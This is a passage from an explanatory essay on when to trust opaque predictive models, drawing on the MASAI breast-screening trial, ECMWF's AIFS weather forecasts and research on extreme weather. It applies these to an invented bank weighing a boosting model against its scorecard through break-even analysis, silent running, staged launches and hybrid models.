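| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

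The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. AI met this criterion because the measured rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. But the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline is a little stronger than the evidence.

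Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help, but others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity can't distinguish between the two. It is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises even if every extra cancer is harmless. The expert panel behind the position paper thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Nobody has yet shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

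Even so, the trial provided evidence that a test on old images can't. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers. Such a study can show whether the software marks the right spot, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark or what happens when only one radiologist reads most mammograms. In old records, a mark on a mammogram that both radiologists cleared also counts as a false alarm unless a cancer appeared later. In the trial, radiologists could call such women back and check whether they had cancer.

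A model's retrospective scores can improve even if it gets no better at detecting interval cancers, which matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45 percent. MASAI tested the older version, so a clinic that installs the newer one is relying on a trial of different software.

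Nobody had to explain why the network gave a mammogram a score of 10. But a radiologist read every image and decided whom to call back, so the trial supports using the network alongside radiologists and provides little evidence about using it without them.

### Weather forecasts from a learned model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has long calculated its forecasts from the laws of physics. On February 25, 2025, it also began regular use of a neural network called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to ECMWF (2025), the network learned from past weather how conditions develop, and it makes a forecast with about a thousandth of the energy that the physics-based model uses. In July, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

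ECMWF compares both systems' forecasts with the actual weather. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the learned model's errors were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller for forecasts several days ahead. Its rain forecasts were as good as physics-based ones made half a day to a day later. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones much better, but tended to underestimate their strength.

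The physics-based model keeps running partly because it works on a finer grid, 9 kilometres against 31 for the learned model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls it indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. The learned model also can't start without it, because both models begin from the same estimate of current conditions, which combines about 60 million observations with an earlier short forecast from the physics-based model.

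This dependence caused some trouble in May 2026. When ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model, it had to release at the same time a new version of the learned model adjusted to data from the upgraded system. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some forecasts got worse, most of all in the Arctic, though the decline was smaller when ECMWF checked them against direct observations. A lender has the same problem when a credit bureau changes how it calculates an input, but the lender seldom learns the effect so quickly.

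### Weather more extreme than the training data

A model with good average scores could still fail on the rare storms and heatwaves where a forecast matters most. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by training two versions of the network FourCastNet, one on all weather from 1979 to 2015 and the other without any period that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. They then used both to forecast 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class.

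The version trained on everything predicted the storms fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The other version's forecasts barely exceeded the strongest storms it had been trained on. When a forecast began from a storm already stronger than those, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Removing the same amount of data at random did not cause these failures. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so an average held-out score did not show which one would miss a Category 5 storm.

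Encouragingly, versions trained on strong storms from one ocean but not another could often predict strong storms in the second. A model can apparently predict an event that is new to a place if it was trained on similar events elsewhere.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts of actual record-breaking weather. They counted 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, each a temperature at one grid point that was higher than any reading there for that month from 1979 to 2017. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than three leading AI models at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

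Six months later, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that the ranking depends heavily on the measure. If researchers check only the occasions when a record fell, a model that forecasts too many records looks good, because its false alarms fall on other days. The physics-based model tended to win on that measure. The AI models generally did better on measures that also count false alarms. (The earlier study had tried to allow for this by also checking the records each model forecast, and the physics-based model still won.)

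Single forecasts from AI models have another disadvantage. Developers train many of these models to minimise the average squared error, which rewards a forecast near the middle of the possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, therefore compared ensembles. Three days ahead, two AI ensembles had Brier scores for record heat 21 and 24 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's. These are the shares of records in 2022 that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble:

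| Ensemble | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with a statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |

A simple correction to the physics-based forecasts closed the gap in missed records, though the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores. Part of the AI models' apparent advantage came from comparing them with a baseline that nobody had improved, as also happened with lenders' old scorecards.

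The AI ensembles also did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations but had mixed results against another standard dataset. The study covers one year and only temperature. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the better of two AI ensembles located about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble, but underestimated peak winds.

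The evidence now favours AI for forecasting record heat and the paths of cyclones, but not the strength of cyclones. It doesn't establish how AI performs in weather unlike any in its training data. Even record heat may not be a test of this, because a record temperature for London may be ordinary for a summer day in Seville, and the network has learned from both. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out failures beyond the range of the training data, and Sun and colleagues deliberately produced such a failure. None of these studies tested ECMWF's own learned model.

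### Would the same evidence persuade in lending and insurance?

Weather forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they can check the outcome everywhere, whatever they predicted. Breast screening takes longer to evaluate, and MASAI's researchers waited two years for interval cancers to appear before publishing the final results in 2026, almost five years after the trial began. But they could still count cancers among the women they had cleared as well as those they had called back.

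A lender that counts defaults within 12 months gets its results sooner than the MASAI trial did, so the delay alone doesn't rule out a convincing test. The larger problem is that the lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. Default patterns can also change while the lender waits, and applicants may tailor their applications to the model, whereas tumours look much the same from year to year and don't adapt to the software.

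A lender could still run a trial. Suppose the invented bank let the scorecard decide on a random half of its applicants and the boosting model on the other half. If 3.0 percent of the scorecard's loans and 2.8 percent of the boosting model's loans defaulted, as in the earlier test, the bank would need about 220,000 loans, or more than three and a half years of lending, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

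The bank could get an answer much sooner from the applicants whom only one model approves. In the test, 9.2 percent of those whom only the scorecard approved defaulted, compared with 6.0 percent of those whom only the boosting model approved. At those rates, about 1,100 loans of each kind would be enough. The bank would make that many in seven months and have the outcomes a year later, but it would still learn nothing about people both models refuse.

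Car insurers have more complete outcome data, because they see the claims of everyone they insure, whichever model set the price. Most claims arrive within the policy year, though serious injuries can take much longer to settle. An insurer can therefore score its customers with a new model, leave their prices unchanged and wait for the claims. This won't show who would leave or join at the new prices. Trying the prices on a random half of customers would, but identical drivers would then be charged different amounts, which state rules on unfair discrimination probably don't allow.

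ECMWF and the Swedish clinics also had a backup. The physics-based model still makes its own forecast every time, and a radiologist looks at every mammogram. A bank can likewise keep running its scorecard, and an insurer its old rating table. Human review is harder to copy, because a radiologist can judge from the image whether a marked spot is a tumour, while a loan officer can't tell from an application whether the borrower will default.

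MASAI tested one version of the software on women in a national programme that invites everyone aged 40 to 74, so a clinic elsewhere can judge how closely its own patients match them. Who applies to a lender depends on its advertising, its brokers and its competitors' prices, any of which can change within a month. An insurer is in a better position than a lender because it files its prices state by state and most of its customers renew.

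Mistakes are also easier to correct in some fields than in others. Forecasters replace a bad five-day forecast with a better one before the day arrives, although a missed warning can lead to deaths. Clinics can correct a false alarm with further tests, and a woman whose cancer they miss may still notice symptoms or return for the next screening. An insurer can correct a price at renewal. A bank can absorb the loss on a bad loan, but nobody corrects a wrong refusal unless the applicant can challenge it.

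London's argument also relies on patients and doctors wanting the same thing. A woman at a screening clinic benefits if the clinic uses a more accurate model. The bank's boosting model saves money partly by refusing applicants whom the scorecard would have approved, most of whom would have repaid. Even if a trial proved that the model reduces defaults, the bank would still owe each refused applicant the reasons for its decision.

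## Weighing the decision with numbers

The invented bank can now use its findings to decide whether to replace the scorecard with the boosting model. A bad enough answer to any one of these questions should stop the bank from switching, however well the model does on the others.

| Question | Answer that stops deployment |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the gain real? | On later loans, the confidence interval for the gain includes zero |
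| 2. Does an interpretable model capture it? | The rest of the gain is worth less than the extra cost of governing an opaque model |
| 3. Can the bank give true reasons where it owes them? | The reasons in its letters often fail the bank's own checks |
| 4. Would the bank notice a failure and undo it in time? | It has no early warning, or no fallback that it has tested |
| 5. Does the gain exceed the expected cost of failure? | A bad year is more likely than the bank can afford |

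Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the bank doesn't need to test the reasons from a model whose gain turns out to be due to chance. The third question comes before the fifth because a larger saving can't make up for false reasons.

### The additive model

If the boosting model's lead holds up on later loans, it would save $720,000 a year in defaults compared with the scorecard, as estimated from the test loans. Validating it, monitoring it and checking its refusal letters would cost $200,000 a year more than for the scorecard, so the net gain would be $520,000 a year.

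Suppose an additive model captures 80 percent of the saving, or $576,000, and costs no more to govern than the scorecard. The boosting model adds the other $144,000 but costs $200,000, so even in a good year it would leave the bank $56,000 worse off than the additive model would. The bank should deploy the additive model and doesn't need to estimate the chance of a bad year.

The boosting model stops being worthwhile once the additive model captures about 72 percent of the saving, because the rest is then worth only $200,000. The bank's additive model had an AUC of 0.751, which recovers 0.011 of the 0.015 gain, or 73 percent. If savings are proportional to AUC, the bank is almost exactly at the 72 percent threshold, and 20,000 test loans are far too few to tell whether it is above or below. When the two are this close, the additive model is the better choice because it is almost as accurate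 and gives exact contributions for the refusal letters.

### The break-even chance of a bad year

If the search finds no such additive model, the bank has to compare the boosting model with the scorecard. Suppose the boosting model causes 600 more defaults than the scorecard in a shift year, meaning a year in which the link between borrowers' records and default changes sharply. At $6,000 each, those defaults cost $3.6 million, and governance costs bring the total loss to $3.8 million.

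Nobody knows the yearly chance of a shift, p. For government rules whose benefits can't be estimated, Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends break-even analysis, which asks how large the unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision. Here the expected gain and loss are equal when

(1 − p) × $520,000 = p × $3,800,000

which gives p = 520,000 / 4,320,000, or about 12 percent. The bank should keep the scorecard if it expects a shift more often than about one year in eight. If monitoring halves the loss from extra defaults to $1.8 million, the break-even chance rises to about 21 percent, or one year in five.

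The frequency of US recessions gives a rough idea of the real chance. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* gives an average of 75 months from one peak to the next between 1945 and 2020, which means about a 16 percent chance of a recession starting in any year. At 16 percent, the boosting model would lose an average of about $170,000 a year without the monitoring and gain about $117,000 with it.

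Recessions are an imperfect guide because a shift can happen without one. According to the New York Fed's *Household Debt Balances Grow Modestly; Early Delinquencies Level Out for Non-Housing Debts*, the rate at which student loans became at least 90 days overdue rose from 0.70 percent at the end of 2024 to 16.19 percent a year later. KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* attributes the rise to the return of payment reporting after a pause. The rates for car loans and credit cards hardly changed.

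The 21 percent figure also depends on fast monitoring. To halve the loss, the bank has to return to the scorecard after about six months, assuming the extra defaults come evenly from loans made throughout the year. Full default results would not be available by then, so the bank would have to act on early signs such as missed first payments. With a 16 percent chance of a shift, the bank breaks even if it switches back after a little more than eight months.

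Intervening only when a model's condition calls for it is probably better than retraining on a fixed schedule. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared the two approaches on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 and found that intervening only when needed could keep the model's reliability steadier at a much lower cost.

### Which inputs matter most

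The saving comes from a test, the bank's records show what a default costs, and the bank can budget for governance. The 600 extra defaults, the chance of a shift and the effect of monitoring are guesses. The next table changes one input at a time, without the benefit of monitoring:

| Input | Starting value | Worse value | Break-even chance | Better value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
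| Yearly saving | $720,000 | $340,000 | 4% | $1.1 million | 19% |
| Extra defaults in a shift year | 600 | 1,200 | 7% | 300 | 21% |
| Extra governance cost | $200,000 | $400,000 | 7% | $100,000 | 14% |
| Cost of a default | $6,000 | $3,000 | 7% | $12,000 | 14% |

The two values for the saving are roughly the ends of its confidence interval, so uncertainty about the test result alone can put the break-even chance anywhere from 4 to 19 percent. The cost of a default affects the break-even chance less, because a higher cost raises both the saving and the loss.

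Comparing the boosting model with the additive model changes the answer more than any of these. If the additive model captures half the saving, the boosting model adds only $160,000 a year after governance costs. If the boosting model also causes 600 more defaults than the additive model in a shift year, the break-even chance of such a year is 4 percent. If the additive model captures 80 percent of the saving, the boosting model is the worse choice however unlikely a shift year is.

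The estimate of 600 extra defaults may be too pessimistic. Machine learning's lead shrank on later loans in Wang and Perkins's study, but an opaque model won't necessarily do worse than a scorecard in a shock. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, found that a Chinese lender's machine learning model predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models did after a regulatory change cut the supply of credit in 2017. That model also used non-traditional data, which may account for some of its advantage. If the boosting model merely tied with the scorecard in a shift year, the bank would lose only the $200,000 for governance, and the break-even chance would be 72 percent.

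*Breaking Bad?* (Farber, 2014) warns that break-even analysis can give false confidence. People who can't estimate a risk may be no better at setting limits on it, and optimism and groupthink lead them to dismiss rare disasters. Suppose four shifts in five cause 300 extra defaults and the fifth causes 1,800. The average is 600, but a committee that plans for a typical shift will use 300 and calculate a break-even chance of 21 percent instead of 12 percent. If the chance of a shift is 16 percent, the committee would deploy a model it should reject.

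### Running the model silently

Short of full deployment, the bank can let the boosting model score every live application while the scorecard makes all the decisions. Engineers call this a shadow deployment, and *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as usually the first step in deploying a model.

Running a model on new patients without showing doctors its predictions can catch failures that testing on held-out data misses. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images. When they ran it on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

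The new patients were younger and more of them had obstructed right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and after retraining it was 0.91 in a second silent trial. Nobody had relied on the faulty predictions.

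Smaller declines are common. *DEPLOYR* reports silent trials of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records, and the paper recommends basing the final decision on the silent-trial figures. By that standard, the bank should recompute its 0.015 from live applications before relying on the $720,000.

How long this takes depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. The bank could find a broken data feed within days but would need more than a year to count defaults. It would also see outcomes only for applicants the scorecard approved.

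A public service can learn more from running a model silently than the bank can. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that silently listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, though the existing process had given only 12 of the 100 rental assistance. The researchers could check what happened to everyone on the list, whether or not they had received help. The bank can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so silent running doesn't test the boosting model on the applicants whom only that model would approve.

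### Launching in stages

To learn about those applicants, the bank has to lend to some of them. In a staged launch, the bank uses the boosting model to decide a small share of applications and raises the share if the results are good. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for stopping in advance, and the bank could use its withdrawal triggers as those criteria.

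A small launch loses money in a normal year because the bank has to validate and monitor the model however few loans it decides. If the model decides a tenth of the loans, it saves $72,000 but costs $200,000, a net loss of $128,000. The bank accepts that loss to learn how the model performs. In a shift year, the bank loses $560,000 instead of the $3.8 million it would lose with a full launch. In a normal year, the savings cover the $200,000 once the model decides about 28 percent of the loans.

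The bank also has to be able to switch back to the scorecard. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) explains that restoring an old model may require restoring the input definitions and data processing it depended on. If the bank redefines "income" for the boosting model and then switches back, the scorecard may receive an income figure it was not built to use.

In Britain, lenders can run such tests under supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has offered AI Live Testing since October 2025 to firms with mature prototypes that they intend to launch soon. The FCA will publish an evaluation in early 2027, according to its *FS25/5*.

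### Learning from the opaque model without deploying it

The bank can also use the boosting model to choose inputs for a readable one. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) ranked 87 inputs from LendingClub loans by their SHAP values in an XGBoost model. They then fitted additive models (EBMs) to the top-ranked ones. Ten inputs were enough to match XGBoost on loans made after those used for training.

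The opaque model may not have been necessary for this. With all the inputs, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.669 on the later loans, slightly below the EBM's 0.674. Logistic regression also picked out nearly the same top ten inputs. Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune these models extensively, though, so a better-tuned XGBoost model might have outperformed the EBM.

An opaque model is more useful for finding combinations of inputs, but some of the combinations it finds will be accidents of its training data. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, filter these out by training two opaque models on separate data. They keep a pair of inputs only if the second model reproduces enough of the first model's pattern.

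They tried this on 678,013 French car insurance policies. In one pattern that passed, new cars of one brand had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. A pattern linking a car's age to its region looked strong in the first model, but the second model reproduced only 3 percent of it. An average of 12 pairs passed, and adding them to an additive model closed 45 percent of its gap with the opaque model.

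On two credit datasets, the opaque model was no better than the additive one. A lender with similar data would fail the second question and could stop there.

### Sending it only the undecided cases

A hybrid model uses a readable model for most cases and an opaque one for the rest. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) measures a hybrid's transparency as the share of cases that the readable part handles. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) distinguishes two ways to build a hybrid: train the opaque model first and fit the readable part around it, or build the readable part first and train the opaque model to specialise in the remaining cases. With the second method, the opaque model may overfit if few cases remain.

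In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid on the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered in the United States in 2023 never reached a patient. Organisations offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and a kidney that many decline can deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Offering it out of order may save it but passes over patients with higher priority.

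The models estimate the probability p that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to offering a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order, and a penalty of β to needlessly offering an easy-to-place one out of order. The expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping the normal order and βp for departing from it, so keeping it is better when p is above 1/(1 + β). They set β at 0.5, which makes the threshold two-thirds.

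The readable part consists of a decision tree and 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each gives a 99 percent confidence interval for p and recommends an action only if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. If the tree and the rules disagree, or neither recommends anything, the kidney goes to XGBoost, which stands in for a human expert. These are the results for 21,574 test kidneys:

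| How the hybrid decided | Share of kidneys | Hybrid's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rules agreed | 79.4% | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Only the tree recommended an action | 7.8% | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Only the rules recommended an action | 6.4% | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| Sent to XGBoost | 6.5% | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.802 | 0.815 |

The hybrid's readable part settled 93.5 percent of cases. The average cost of the hybrid's decisions was 9.1 percent higher than XGBoost's, and about two-thirds of the increase came from kidneys for which either the tree or the rules, but not both, recommended an action. Also sending those kidneys to XGBoost would cut the increase to about 3 percent, but the readable part would then settle only 79.4 percent of cases.

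Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone unused, the hybrid flagged 1,920 for placement out of order and XGBoost flagged 2,079. The difference of 159 kidneys is a more tangible measure of the loss from using the readable rules, though flagging a kidney doesn't mean that a patient would have received it.

The readable rules also made an audit possible. An AI agent compared 113 of them with medical research and recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Several of the eight sent kidneys out of the usual order because of a high creatinine level, a sign of kidney injury, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can work well after a transplant. The models had learned which kidneys surgeons used to decline, and they score as more accurate when they copy those decisions, even where surgeons should now decide differently.

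Choosing β is a judgement about fairness, and it determines which cases count as uncertain. Setting β to 1 would move the threshold from two-thirds to one-half and change which kidneys are evaluated with XGBoost.

If the bank built a similar hybrid that left 6.5 percent of its 75,000 yearly applicants to the boosting model, that model would handle about 4,900 applicants a year. Far fewer refusal letters would need post-hoc reasons. But the bank would still pay most of the $200,000 for governance, so the hybrid makes sense only if much of the boosting model's advantage comes from those applicants.

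### What the calculation leaves out

The $720,000 goes to the bank, while applicants bear many of the errors. In the test, 908 of the 1,000 people whom only the scorecard approved repaid their loans, as did 940 of the 1,000 whom only the boosting model approved. Over a year's applicants, the switch would deny loans to about 3,400 people who would have repaid them and give loans to about 3,500 others who would also repay. Only the difference of 120 enters the calculation, so the result would be the same if most of the people who lost out lived in one neighbourhood or belonged to one ethnic group.

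Putting a price on each wrong refusal would help only partly. Sunstein discusses giving wheelchair users independent access to public bathrooms. The amount they would pay for it may not reflect how much it improves their lives, and a society may want equal opportunity even when the measured costs exceed the benefits. He still thinks a regulator has to give dignity some weight. A bank can do something similar by reporting who gains and who loses alongside the financial results, and by deciding beforehand what pattern of losses it would not accept.

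The legal duties to give true reasons and not to discriminate don't belong in this calculation. Suppose inaccurate refusal letters carried a 10 percent chance each year of a $2.5 million penalty. The expected cost would be $250,000 a year, and the boosting model would still appear to earn $270,000 in a normal year. A bank that reasoned this way would be planning to mislead thousands of applicants for as long as it remained profitable. If the model fails the third question, the bank has to correct the reasons it gives or use another model, even if the chance of a shift year is zero.
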